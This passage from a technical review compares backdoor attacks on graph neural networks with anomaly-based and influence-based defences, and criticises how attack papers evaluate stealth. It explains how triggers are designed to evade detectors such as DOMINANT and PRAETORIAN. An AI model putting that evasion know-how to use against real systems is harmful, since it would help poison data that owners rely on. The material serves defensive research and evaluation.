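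Zhang and Dai presented their own attack, DPGBA (Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack), as evidence that a trigger can be both effective and ordinary, despite what these results might suggest. DPGBA trains the trigger generator against a second network that learns to distinguish triggers from clean nodes, so the generator learns to produce features that this network classifies as clean. The clean examples exclude nodes with high DOMINANT errors, because otherwise triggers that resembled the graph's genuine outliers could also be classified as clean. Ordinary-looking triggers are harder for a model to learn, so the training objective also makes the representations of triggered nodes more similar to one another and to those of the target class.

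The anomaly detector DOMINANT lowered DPGBA's average attack success rate (ASR) over three GNN architectures by only 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points, to 93.9% on Cora, 91.8% on Pubmed, 94.8% on Flickr and 92.4% on ogbn-arxiv. Five other anomaly detectors did no better, and the ASR against a GCN never fell below 90.9%.

DOMINANT's earlier success therefore depended on attackers not trying to evade it. DPGBA's triggers fit the graph as a whole but differ from their neighbours, like the unaltered node $r$. On Pan and Chen's measure of similarity to neighbours, DPGBA's trigger nodes on ogbn-arxiv scored only 0.09, compared with about 0.8 for both clean nodes and UGBA's triggers. UGBA's triggers stand out instead for their unusually large features. DOMINANT should in principle detect both kinds of anomaly, but in practice it missed the mismatch between DPGBA's triggers and their neighbours.

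### Pruning dissimilar edges

Prune, which Dai and colleagues introduced with UGBA, deletes edges between nodes with low cosine similarity. A variant, Prune+LD, also discards the labels of the nodes at those edges. In tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, Prune cut GTA's ASR from 75.3% to 0.01% on ogbn-arxiv and from 93.1% to 28.1% on Pubmed. Against UGBA, whose objective favors similarity between connected nodes, Prune left the ASR at 93.1% on ogbn-arxiv and 92.9% on Pubmed.

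Reported results for DPGBA against pruning conflict, probably because Zhang and Dai added UGBA's similarity penalty to the attack for this test. They report that it kept an ASR of 88.6% to 94.7% after pruning about a tenth of the edges. Pan and Chen found that Prune reduced the ASR to 20.8% on Cora, 40.7% on Pubmed and 0.2% on ogbn-arxiv, though it stayed at 91.7% on Flickr. However, Zhang and Dai's figures for DOMINANT are identical to those from the runs without the penalty, so it is unclear whether one version of the attack evades both filters.

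### Watching predictions while edges disappear

DOMINANT and Prune look for unusual nodes and edges. Zhang and colleagues' RIGBD (Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense) instead looks for triggers by their influence on predictions. If a prediction depends on a trigger, removing the trigger's edge should change the prediction, even if the trigger looks ordinary.

Removing one edge at a time is slow, and it fails if two edges connect the trigger to its target, because the remaining edge keeps the backdoor active. RIGBD therefore trains a model on the poisoned graph, deletes each edge with a probability of one half, and repeats the deletion 20 times from the original graph. The score of node $i$ is

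$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{KL}\big(p_i,\, p_i^{k}\big),$$

where $p_i$ holds the class probabilities on the full graph, $p_i^k$ holds those in round $k$, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. A single trigger edge vanishes in ten of the 20 rounds on average. Two edges vanish together in five.

The model for this test leaves out each node's own features when it averages. For example, if a node with the value 0.5 has four neighbours at +1, the usual average, which includes the node's own value, is $4.5/5 = 0.9$. Removing two edges lowers it to $2.5/3 = 0.83$, but the average over the neighbours alone stays at 1. In a model with $w = -6$, attaching a trigger node with $x = 0$ and $z = 1$ changes the neighbour average to $(4 - 6)/5 = -0.4$, and it returns to 1 whenever the trigger's edge is missing.

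Clean nodes can be just as unstable. The unaltered $v$ has one neighbour at +1 and one at −1, so its neighbour average is 0 with both edges and becomes +1 or −1 when one edge is removed. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how far a clean node's representation is likely to move, but the bound is tight only for nodes that keep many neighbours, and most nodes in real graphs have few.

RIGBD uses labels to separate such cases from poisoned nodes. It ranks the labelled nodes by score and takes the label of the highest-ranked node as the target class. It then moves down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and treats the target-class nodes above that point as poisoned. The method relies on many poisoned examples sharing a label, which a backdoor attacker cannot avoid because the model needs them to learn the backdoor. An evasion attacker who adds one edge does not create such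 a group of same-label nodes.

On ogbn-arxiv with 565 poisoned nodes, RIGBD detected the nodes carrying triggers with the following results, in percent. A model trained on the clean graph was 65.8% accurate.

| Attack | Precision | Recall | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 90.3 | 84.9 | 0.01 | 66.5 |
| UGBA | 96.3 | 95.6 | 0.01 | 65.2 |
| DPGBA | 93.9 | 90.5 | 0.00 | 65.2 |

Over six datasets and three attacks, the ASR never exceeded 0.34%.

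### Finding triggers and disarming them

Detection alone does not explain the near-zero ASR. Zhang and colleagues removed all DPGBA triggers from the training data, trained a clean GCN and attached triggers at test time. The model still assigned 34.7% of the triggered nodes on Cora and 5.4% on ogbn-arxiv to the target class. They compare these rates with random guessing (14.3% and 2.5%), although the same nodes without triggers would be a better baseline. If the comparison holds, DPGBA is partly an evasion attack, because its triggers resemble the neighbours of target-class nodes.

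RIGBD therefore keeps the suspects and trains the model *against* their labels:

$$\min_f \; \sum_{v \in V_S} \log f(v)_{y_t} + \sum_{v \in V_L \setminus V_S} \ell\big(f(v), y_v\big).$$

The first sum lowers the probability that the model assigns to the target class $y_t$ for each suspect in $V_S$, and the second is ordinary training on the remaining labelled nodes. This training needs only a few suspects to work. When Zhang and colleagues ran only two rounds and deleted only a tenth of the edges, RIGBD found 17.4% of the poisoned nodes, yet the ASR was 1.86%. Removing the same suspects and training normally left the ASR at around 80%.

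A low ASR is thus poor evidence that a defence has located the triggers. A defence can also find most of the triggers and still leave a high ASR. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* tested a detector that finds nine in ten trigger nodes, but deleting the nodes it flagged and retraining still left an average ASR of 66.07%.

### Three measures of abnormality

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks*, returned to anomaly detection in 2025 with MAD (Multidimensional Anomaly Detection). They had noticed that trigger generators produce unnatural feature values even when the attack tries to avoid it. MAD combines three checks:

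- the standard deviation of a node's feature values, which is suspicious if high;
- the distance between the representations of two connected nodes, which is suspicious if large;
- the entropy of a node's class probabilities, $-\sum_j \hat{y}_j \log \hat{y}_j$, which is suspicious if low.

With three classes, predicted probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03. Triggers make predictions more confident, so low entropy makes a node more suspect. But an ordinary paper surrounded by papers on its own topic also gets a confident prediction. MAD deletes anything in the most extreme 3% on any of the three measures for Cora and Pubmed, and anything in the most extreme 1% for the two larger graphs.

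Against GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and a version of UGBA with correct labels, the highest ASR was 3.76% and the largest loss of clean accuracy was 1.5 points. DPGBA's ASR was at most 0.68%. Each of the three checks also reduced DPGBA's ASR sharply when used alone, although the distance check left it at about 15% on ogbn-arxiv. One check measures only the spread of a node's feature values and needs no training, yet it caught triggers that six graph anomaly detectors had missed. Similarly, degree and feature norm outperformed DOMINANT at detecting planted anomalies.

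Zhao and colleagues give no precision or recall, so the number of clean nodes lost is unknown. An ASR this low is also hard to reconcile with the 34.7% that DPGBA achieved on a clean Cora model, unless MAD deletes triggers at test time as well. ASR rose steeply when the thresholds were badly chosen. Zhao and colleagues advise tuning the thresholds for each dataset, but an owner who does not know the trigger cannot measure ASR. They did not test an attacker who knows the three checks. Such an attacker could add the standard deviation to the generator's objective, much as DPGBA added the output of a second network.

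### Correlation inside a trigger, influence outside it

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (May 2026) introduces PRAETORIAN, a defence built on the premise that a successful trigger must outweigh the genuine evidence at the target. A trigger can do this through a few highly influential nodes or through the combined influence of many.

In the small model with $w = -3$, a single trigger node can flip even the node with ten neighbours. If the attacker attaches this trigger to $v$, hiding the trigger's features moves $v$'s score by 0.75, while hiding the +1 neighbour's features moves it by only 0.25, so the trigger stands out. With $w = -1$, the attacker needs three trigger nodes to flip the ten-neighbour node. Each has no more influence than a genuine neighbour with a value of +1 or −1, but the three nodes are similar and in one place.

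PRAETORIAN measures both signs. For influence, it hides the features of node $i$, runs the classifier again and averages the change in the predictions for the node's neighbours:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \Big( \text{KL}\big(y_j \,\|\, \bar{y}_j\big) + \text{JS}\big(y_j \,\|\, \bar{y}_j\big) \Big).$$

Here $y_j$ and $\bar{y}_j$ are the predictions for neighbour $j$ before and after, and JS is a symmetric relative of KL. For correlation, an autoencoder learns to restore hidden features from a node's surroundings, and the score is

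$$S_{\text{int}}(i) = \frac{1}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}(i)},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}(i)$ is the error in restoring node $i$. DOMINANT suspects nodes that are hard to reconstruct, and PRAETORIAN suspects nodes that are too easy. A repeated trigger pattern is easy to memorise, so two of its nodes give away the third. A group of nearly identical honest accounts could presumably score high for the same reason.

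PRAETORIAN combines the two scores and passes them along the edges to the labelled nodes. It looks for a gap between a small group with high scores and the rest, and acts only if at least five suspect nodes share a label. If the scores do not form two separate groups, it flags no nodes, whereas DOMINANT and MAD each delete a fixed share of nodes even from a clean graph. After detection, PRAETORIAN trains the model against the suspect nodes' labels, as RIGBD does, but includes the trigger nodes as well as their targets.

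The table shows the percentage of trigger nodes found with one or both scores, followed by the ASR.

| Attack and dataset | Correlation only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, ogbn-arxiv | 0.0 / 96.0 | 88.7 / 0.0 | 88.9 / 0.0 |
| UGBA, ogbn-arxiv | 91.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 99.1 | 91.0 / 0.1 |
| UGBA, Pubmed | 19.0 / 54.4 | 92.0 / 4.1 | 94.5 / 3.7 |
| DPGBA, ogbn-arxiv | 86.6 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 92.7 | 86.6 / 0.0 |
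| DPGBA, Pubmed | 100.0 / 3.7 | 1.0 / 88.1 | 100.0 / 2.2 |

The influence score alone detects nothing when the nodes of a trigger are redundant, because hiding one node leaves the others to activate the backdoor. The correlation score alone misses GTA on ogbn-arxiv. The two rows for UGBA show that the score that succeeds depends on the dataset as well as the attack, so an owner could not choose one in advance.

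Across four attacks and four datasets, PRAETORIAN detected trigger nodes with 98.6% precision and 91.2% recall, and the nodes they were attached to with 98.5% precision and 94.6% recall. The lowest recall was 70.3%, for SBA's trigger nodes on Pubmed, where often only one trigger node is connected to the target.

### Which baseline figures to believe

The abstract of *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* puts the average ASR under earlier defences at more than 20%, and the introduction at 35% or more. The detailed results, in percent, support the introduction:

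| Defence | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.01 | 67.89 |
| GNNGuard | 35.05 | 66.37 |
| DOMINANT | 53.19 | 65.44 |
| RIGBD | 55.40 | 66.39 |
| Prune | 62.33 | 65.25 |
| PRAETORIAN | 0.55 | 68.83 |

Models trained on clean graphs averaged 69.45% accuracy, 0.62 points higher than models defended with PRAETORIAN. The loss was much larger on Cora under GTA. The attack itself lowered clean accuracy from 83.6% to 75.9%, and PRAETORIAN recovered only one point of that. An attack that lowers accuracy this much hardly meets the usual definition of a backdoor, and an owner with a good test set might notice it.

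The comparison uses DOMINANT and Prune only during training, although both can also run at test time. This puts them at a disadvantage, but it cannot fully explain why GTA's ASR on Pubmed under DOMINANT was 94.9%, compared with 0 in the 2024 experiment. If DOMINANT had again found all the training triggers, the model would have had no backdoor to learn.

RIGBD's figures vary even more. The table gives its ASR in percent according to four sets of researchers.

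| Source | Poisoned nodes, Pubmed / ogbn-arxiv | UGBA, Pubmed | DPGBA, Pubmed | GTA, ogbn-arxiv | DPGBA, ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 160 / 565 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 40 / 160 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 6.5 | 11.4 |
| *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* | 40 / 565 | 95.5 | 95.9 | 94.6 | 61.5 |
| Pan and Chen | 160 / 565 | 11.8 | 1.6 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

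*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* attributes the gap to RIGBD's sensitivity to attack strength, since RIGBD works better when many nodes are poisoned. That could account for some of the difference on Pubmed, although Zhao and colleagues obtained low rates there with only 40 poisoned nodes. It does not explain the gap on ogbn-arxiv, where three of the four used 565. The way the triggers attach may matter more. In the PRAETORIAN experiments, DPGBA learned to connect each trigger on ogbn-arxiv by three edges. RIGBD drops all three together in only one round in eight, an average of 2.5 of its 20 rounds. This would not explain the result for GTA, and differences in tuning are another possibility.

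### Attackers who know the defence

PRAETORIAN is the only one of these defences whose developers describe a range of attacks designed against it. The attack that is hardest for it to stop uses a single trigger node, so there is no correlation within the trigger. It attaches this node only to nodes that already belong to the target class, so hiding the trigger changes their predictions little. On Cora with ten poisoned nodes, a version of this attack based on DPGBA had an ASR of 53.7% without a defence. PRAETORIAN found 26% of the trigger nodes and reduced the ASR to 18.1%. For a version based on UGBA, it reduced the ASR from 92.2% to 6.8%.

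The DPGBA version that evades detection is much weaker than the original, even with no defence present. The attacker cannot make up for this by poisoning more nodes. With 160 poisoned nodes instead of ten, the undefended ASR rose to 81.2%, but PRAETORIAN then detected 89.5% of the triggers and cut the ASR to zero.

Another attack adds random noise to the features of larger triggers, which makes them harder to restore, and spreads the backdoor over more nodes. To keep an ASR of 80% under PRAETORIAN, the attacker needed at least 80 poisoned nodes or very large triggers, and clean accuracy fell by ten points or more. Attacks that optimised the trigger against the whole defence, used weak triggers in training and strong ones at test time, or aimed at several target classes had an ASR of at most 2.2% or close to zero.

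This is better evidence than there is for the other defences, but the same people designed both PRAETORIAN and the attacks. DOMINANT looked just as convincing against GTA and UGBA until DPGBA was designed to evade it.

### When no edge carries the trigger

SPEAR puts its trigger in a node's own features, so RIGBD has no trigger edge to test. In the small model, setting $v$'s own $z$ to 1 creates a trigger that remains whichever edges are deleted. RIGBD's detection model is also unsuited to SPEAR because its averages leave out the node's own features.

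CoGBD (Consistency-guided Graph Backdoor Defense), which Pan and Chen proposed in May 2026, covers both kinds of trigger. It trains a GCN encoder with two decoders. One estimates a node's features $x_i$, and the other estimates the combined features $m_i$ of its neighbours. The suspicion score is

$$e_i = \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert m_i - \hat{m}_i \rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x_i - \hat{m}_i \rVert^2,$$

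where $\hat{x}_i$ and $\hat{m}_i$ are the estimates and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights. The last term compares a node with what its neighbourhood should look like. If $v$ has $z = 1$ and the decoder expects $z = 0$ around it, the term is large. It is also large for the unaltered $r$, which clashes with its neighbours in the same way. CoGBD is therefore an anomaly detector, and it measures no influence at all.

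CoGBD treats the 3% of nodes with the highest scores as suspicious. It cuts the edges of suspected trigger nodes and trains against the labels of suspected targets, with weights meant to limit the harm from false alarms. The table compares CoGBD with RIGBD under SPEAR, with results shown as ASR / clean accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | No defence | RIGBD | CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.3 / 84.1 | 62.3 / 83.9 | 0.0 / 83.4 |
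| Pubmed | 92.8 / 84.9 | 90.0 / 85.4 | 7.3 / 84.8 |
| Flickr | 100.0 / 44.3 | 100.0 / 43.5 | 0.0 / 43.6 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 96.6 / 66.9 | 96.6 / 66.6 | 0.0 / 67.2 |

With CoGBD as the defense, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA had an attack success rate of at most 2.9%, and clean accuracy never fell by more than one point. On ogbn-arxiv, CoGBD detected all nodes poisoned by SPEAR or GTA, 91.3% of those poisoned by UGBA and 85.9% of those poisoned by DPGBA. It detected every trigger node from GTA and UGBA but only 69.3% of those from DPGBA.

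Pan and Chen report recall for these tests but not precision. However, precision is limited because CoGBD flags a fixed 3% of the nodes. The training part of ogbn-arxiv has about 135,000 nodes, so CoGBD flags about 4,060, and SPEAR poisons 565. Even with perfect recall, at most 14% of the flagged nodes can be poisoned. Without the weights for false alarms, clean accuracy under SPEAR drops from 67.2% to 63.9%, so false alarms do affect the model.

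The Flickr results leave it partly unclear why CoGBD works. On that dataset, SPEAR's poisoned nodes resemble their neighbours about as much as clean nodes do, so the mismatch that CoGBD looks for is almost absent. Other parts of the score or the training step must therefore contribute to the ASR of zero. The attacks in these tests also predate CoGBD, so they were not designed to evade it. The obvious next test is a feature trigger chosen to match each node's neighbours.

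### Poisoned graphs among clean ones

In graph classification, a detector compares each whole graph with the rest of the training set. Methods designed for single nodes do not carry over directly. SBA rewires existing nodes, so there may be no added node to delete and no single edge that connects the trigger to its target.

SBA's fixed random trigger is dense by default, so a search for dense subgraphs might find it in an otherwise sparse graph. But a legitimate group of friends can be equally dense, and GTA's trigger may stand out less because it is placed where it requires few changes. The search would also miss triggers that consist only of features.

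Defenders can also look for a trigger by its influence on the prediction. If GNNExplainer or a similar tool identifies the part of a poisoned graph that decides the prediction, that part should be the trigger, and it should recur in other graphs with the same label. Zhao and colleagues class two explanation-based methods, XGBD by Guan and colleagues (2023) and one by Downer and colleagues (2024), as detection methods, which reveal an attack but do not remove the trigger.

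Poisoned examples are often less rare in graph classification than in node classification. Consider a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of poisoned graphs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. At SBA's default poisoning rate of 5%, it would flag 44 poisoned graphs and 47 clean ones on Twitter, few enough for someone to inspect.

A recurring explanation does not prove that there is a backdoor, because the same small group of atoms can give many molecules the same property, and a good classifier should rely on that group. To distinguish such a group from a trigger, the owner has to check whether the labels are correct, for example by retesting some of the compounds. This check would not identify the trigger in a clean-label attack, because every label is correct.

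## Why attack studies rarely test detection

Most of the detection results so far come from papers that propose a detector or a defence. Papers that propose an attack usually report how many predictions it changes, and readers have to trust that nobody would notice the edits. The table lists twelve attacks as a check on this impression, and its last column shows whether the researchers reported how many of the altered nodes or edges a detector found.

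| Attack | Measure of success | Stealth constraint | Detector run on the altered data? | Altered items located? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack (2018) | Targets misclassified | Budget, tests of degrees and feature combinations | No | No |
| Metattack (2019) | Error after retraining | Budget, test of degrees | No | No |
| GTA (2020) | ASR, clean accuracy | Small trigger, placed where it needs few changes | No | No |
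| Structack (2021) | Accuracy after retraining | Budget, tests of degrees and clustering | Only tests that compare the whole graph with the original | No |
| PR-BCD (2021), as Ngo and colleagues use it | Targets misclassified | Budget | No | No |
| Injection with a homophily term (2022) | Accuracy of defended models | Limits on new nodes and edges, homophily term | Filters for dissimilar edges | No, judged by accuracy |
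| UGBA (2023) | ASR, clean accuracy | Few poisoned nodes, similarity penalty | Filter for dissimilar edges | No, judged by ASR |
| DPGBA (2024) | ASR, clean accuracy | Triggers that a second network accepts as clean | Six anomaly detectors and a filter | No, judged by ASR |
| NMA (2025) | Targets misclassified | Budget equal to the target's degree | No | No |
| Adaptive PGD (2025) | Accuracy | Lowest possible score on a chosen test | Four whole-graph tests and the edge scorer LEO | Yes, AUC for edges |
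| L¹D-RND (2026) | Targets misclassified | Budget of one to five edits | No | No |
| Single-node trigger against PRAETORIAN (2026) | ASR | One trigger node, attached only to target-class nodes | PRAETORIAN | Yes, share of trigger nodes found |

The sample mixes attacks that later papers often use for comparison with a few recent ones, so it cannot show how common it is across the field to omit detection tests. In half of the rows, the researchers ran no detector on the altered data. Only two rows report how many altered items a detector found, and both come from papers whose main contribution is a measure of noticeability or a defence. The sample therefore better supports the narrower claim that attack papers sometimes test a filter but seldom report what it finds.

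An older survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020), supports the same conclusion. Its 14-row table of representative attacks has columns for the attacker's knowledge, the target, the timing, the type of change, the application and the model under attack. No column covers stealth or detection.

### Backdoor papers and their filters

Backdoor papers are the clearest exception to this pattern. Pan and Chen credit two of the defences they compare, pruning and outlier detection, to the papers that introduced the UGBA and DPGBA attacks. Each of those papers uses a filter to show that earlier triggers fail.

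No source explains why backdoor researchers test detection more often than other attack researchers. One likely reason is that a backdoor needs repeated triggers in training data that the owner can inspect, so filtering that data is an obvious defense. Another may be that researchers need to show that a new attack improves on earlier ones, and evading a filter that stops those attacks is an easy improvement to demonstrate.

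The second reason is that the triggers in UGBA and DPGBA were each designed to pass the kind of filter they were then tested against. Such a test shows that an attacker can evade that filter, but not how the attack would fare against another kind of detector, such as PRAETORIAN or CoGBD.

### Reasons that researchers state

The most direct reason is the definition of success. Sun and colleagues define an attack as a slight change after which the graph is still similar to the original by some measure, but the model performs much worse. They write the similarity requirement as a limit on a distance,

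$$\mathcal{Q}(\hat{G}, G) < \epsilon.$$

A detector with score $s$ and threshold $\tau$ would impose a different limit, $s(\hat{G}) \le \tau$. The score is computed from the altered graph alone, without comparing it to the original. Adding one very odd edge can therefore satisfy the distance limit but violate the detector's. Researchers who start from the usual definition can fully solve their problem without running a detector.

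When Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack's edges with ordinary ones, they wrote that knowing what makes an edit so harmful could help to detect attacks, but they left the question open. In the earlier Nettack paper, Zügner and colleagues treated methods for making models more robust as out of scope.

Researchers also use a budget or a statistical test in place of a detector, and several explain why. Zügner and Günnemann argue that significant changes to the degree distribution are very likely to be noticed. Jin and colleagues write that attackers should keep their changes unnoticeable because the changes would otherwise be easy to detect. Neither argument implies that changes which pass the test would escape detection.

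The words that Nettack changed in Cora-ML illustrate this gap. Without the test of feature combinations, the ten words it changed most often in papers on neural networks had occurred at most 10 times in that class, and one of them, "david", had never occurred there. With the test, the ten most often changed had occurred between 5 and 38 times. Zügner and colleagues conclude that the first kind of change would be easy to notice and the second more subtle. This is plausible, but they did not test whether a reader or a program could pick out the altered papers. The second list includes "bayesian", "inference" and "probabilistic", which are typical of papers on probabilistic models, another class in the same data. A detector that compared a paper's words with those of the papers it cites might flag such changes.

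According to Jo and colleagues, attackers use detection tests to evaluate their own attacks and assume the defender will run the same tests. The results are only as informative as that assumption is realistic, and Jo and colleagues argue that the usual tests assume a naive defender. The large benchmark by Ngo and colleagues also rests partly on an untested assumption about detection. It uses targeted attacks partly because these are "often harder to detect in real systems", but its results are misclassification rates, which cannot confirm this.

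An attacker's ability to adapt to a fixed detector is also a poor reason to leave detectors out of attack papers. If a standard detector finds most of an attack's edits, the published version of the attack fails against any owner who runs that detector. A better version may exist, but someone still has to build it and measure how much harm it does. Sun and colleagues note that adaptive attacks, mostly on other kinds of data, have shown detection and defence to be hard in general, but they do not give this as a reason for leaving detectors out. Adaptive attackers are a much more serious problem for papers that propose a detector, because those papers claim protection against attacks that nobody has designed yet.

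### Reasons that have to be inferred

Robust models offer researchers a way to study defence without locating any edits. Pan and Chen write the defender's aim as

$$\min_f \sum_{v \in V_{UC}} \ell\big(f(v), y_v\big) - \sum_{u \in V_{UB}} \ell\big(f(u), y_t\big),$$

where $V_{UC}$ contains the clean test nodes and $V_{UB}$ the triggered ones. The first sum rewards correct predictions on clean nodes, and the second rewards predictions other than the target class $y_t$ on triggered nodes. A model can achieve both without identifying a single trigger. Pan and Chen report recall as well, but the formula does not require it.

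Accuracy lets researchers compare a filter, a robust architecture and adversarial training in one table, while only the filter produces a list of suspects. This convenience probably discourages tests of detection, though this is an inference. A study can still evaluate both. Jo and colleagues used LEO both to rank edges and to remove suspicious ones before training, and report up to 12.4% better accuracy than the best competing method, even with robust GNNs.

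Defenders also usually lack the original graph. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Pan and Chen assume a defender who has only the poisoned graph. Nobody in the sample gives this as a reason for not running detectors, and it would be a weak one. DOMINANT and LEO each work from a single graph, and researchers who plan an attack know every edit, so they can score any detector's output.

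A more convincing explanation, though also an inferred one, is that the two fields use different benchmarks. Researchers have mostly validated anomaly detectors on planted cliques and swapped features, which differ from the edits that attackers make. Many detectors also score nodes, whereas an evasion attacker may add one edge. If a detector correctly flags an attacked node with 20 edges, the graph's owner still has 20 edges to check. To test detection, an attack researcher would first have to choose a detector, adapt it to edges and show that it works, since a missed attack might otherwise reflect a poor detector rather than a stealthy attack.

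Unfamiliarity with anomaly research does not seem to explain why the earliest attack papers rarely test detection. The Nettack and Metattack papers, both co-written by Günnemann, distinguish adversarial examples from outliers, and both cite another paper he co-wrote, from 2018, as a source on outliers in graphs. The distinction is correct, but it may have made anomaly detection look like a separate problem.

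The computation required explains little of why attack studies rarely test detection. Ngo and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments, and checking the feature similarity of one added edge would have taken almost no computation in comparison. Computation matters more once the attacker has to adapt to the detector.

### When the omission matters

A study of a model's worst-case sensitivity does not need a detector. If one added edge changes a prediction, the model is fragile at that point, however odd the edge looks. An indexing error or an honest but unusual collaboration could produce the same edge. Exact verification covers every permitted change, including those that any filter would catch. Zügner and colleagues assume an attacker who sees the whole graph because this gives a reliable analysis of the worst case, and Jin and colleagues justify white-box attacks similarly. Sensitivity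 results also stay valid when detectors improve, whereas a detection rate applies only to the detector and the version of the attack that were tested.

A study that only measures a model's sensitivity doesn't need a degree test or a homophily constraint. Researchers who add one and call the attack unnoticeable are making a claim about detection, which needs its own evidence. In the Nettack experiments, Zügner and colleagues tested how much the attacker has to know. They found that a direct attack still did significant damage when the attacker saw only 10% of the graph, while an influencer attack needed about 75%. They did not vary what the defender might do to find the edits.

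An attack's success rate overstates the threat to an owner whose data screening would remove the attack. In Zhang and Dai's tests on Pubmed, UGBA and DPGBA looked about equally dangerous without screening, but screening with DOMINANT stopped UGBA and hardly affected DPGBA. However, a filter that stops every attack but also flags a tenth of all legitimate accounts may harm a company more than the attack would.

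Leaving out detection tests is reasonable when researchers claim only that a model is sensitive to certain changes. It is a serious gap when researchers claim that an attacker could make those changes unnoticed, or when they rank attacks by the threat they pose.

### What a combined evaluation would report

Attack papers already measure harm. A combined evaluation would start by measuring it both without screening and after the owner has acted on the detector's alarms. For poisoning, it would also retrain the model on the unaltered graph, so that readers can separate the attack's effect from chance differences between training runs.

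It would then report detection at a fixed false-alarm rate. If $s(e)$ is the suspicion score of an edge or node $e$, the threshold $\tau_\alpha$ is the value at which the detector flags a share $\alpha$ of the unaltered items. The detection rate is

$$D(\alpha) = P\big(s(e) > \tau_\alpha \mid e \text{ is altered}\big).$$

The owner can choose $\alpha$ based on how many honest edges they can check. An owner who can check 50 of every 5,000 needs to know $D(0.01)$, which the AUC does not provide.

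Suppose a graph has 5,278 genuine edges and 528 added ones. One detector ranks half of the added edges above every genuine edge and scatters the rest at random among the genuine ones. Its AUC is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Another detector spreads all the added edges evenly among the more suspicious half of the genuine ones, which also gives an AUC of 0.75. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, each flags about 53 genuine edges, but the first finds 267 added edges and the second only 11.

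Researchers can set $\tau_\alpha$ on the clean graph, but an owner would have to set it on a graph that may already contain the attack. The evaluation should therefore give results for both choices.

An overall false-alarm rate can hide how often a detector flags unaltered anomalies, so that rate needs a separate figure. Suppose an attacker has altered 100 nodes in a graph of 10,000, where each node represents a person. Of the 9,900 unaltered nodes, 200 are unusual. Two detectors each find 90 of the altered nodes and raise 99 false alarms, a rate of 1%. If the first detector's false alarms are spread evenly over the unaltered nodes, it flags about two of the unusual ones. If the second detector's false alarms all fall on unusual nodes, it flags about half of them. The second detector mostly responds to unusualness, and its errors fall on a small group of honest people.

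Scoring the same node before and after the attack would also help. Jin and colleagues describe attacks that work through "bad actor" nodes, such as hoax articles in Wikipedia, which already have only a few, random links to real articles. A detector might therefore flag a hoax article before anyone attacks the classifier. That flag would be useful, but it would not show that the detector had detected the attack.

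Suitable data for testing detection is hard to find. Cora and the other standard attack datasets do not label organic anomalies. Fraud datasets have labels, but a labelled fraudster may have chosen connections to mislead a detector, so the supposedly unaltered data might already contain alterations. Planted anomalies avoid this problem only if researchers also remove the traces in degree and feature norm that make them easy to find. The safest choice would be a dataset whose entries someone has checked against their sources.

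The last part is an attacker who knows the detector and its threshold. The small averaging model shows what to measure. Node $v$ has the value 0.5 and neighbours at +1 and −1. Suppose a detector flags every edge whose two nodes differ by more than $\tau$, and the owner checks flagged edges against their source and removes only the false ones. The usual attack connects $v$ to a −1 node. The difference is 1.5, so at $\tau = 1.2$ the detector flags the edge and the owner removes it.

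An adaptive attacker connects $v$ to a node with the value −0.7 instead. The detector does not flag this edge, and the score of $v$ becomes $(0.5 + 1 - 1 - 0.7)/4 = -0.05$, so the prediction still flips. At $\tau = 0.9$, the lowest value the attacker can use is −0.4. One such edge leaves the score at 0.025, and a second lowers it to −0.06, which flips the prediction. At $\tau = 0.5$, the attacker can use only nodes with values of zero or more, and no number of added edges flips the prediction. A stricter threshold therefore means the attacker needs more edges, and eventually makes the attack impossible, but the owner also has to check more honest edges.

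For a real model, the evaluation would show this trade-off as a curve,

$$H(\alpha) = \max_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \; \text{share of targets misclassified in } S_\alpha(\hat{G}),$$

where $\Phi(G)$ contains the alterations that the budget permits and $S_\alpha(\hat{G})$ is the altered graph after screening at false-alarm rate $\alpha$. If $H$ falls steeply while $\alpha$ is still small, detection gives the owner real protection. If it stays nearly level, the attacker can evade the detector at little cost, as Jo and colleagues found for the older tests of unnoticeability.

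Nobody can compute the maximum harm exactly for a large graph, so researchers would have to report the strongest attack they found, which may understate the harm a better attacker could do. They would also have to repeat the attack for every threshold, which would take the most computation.
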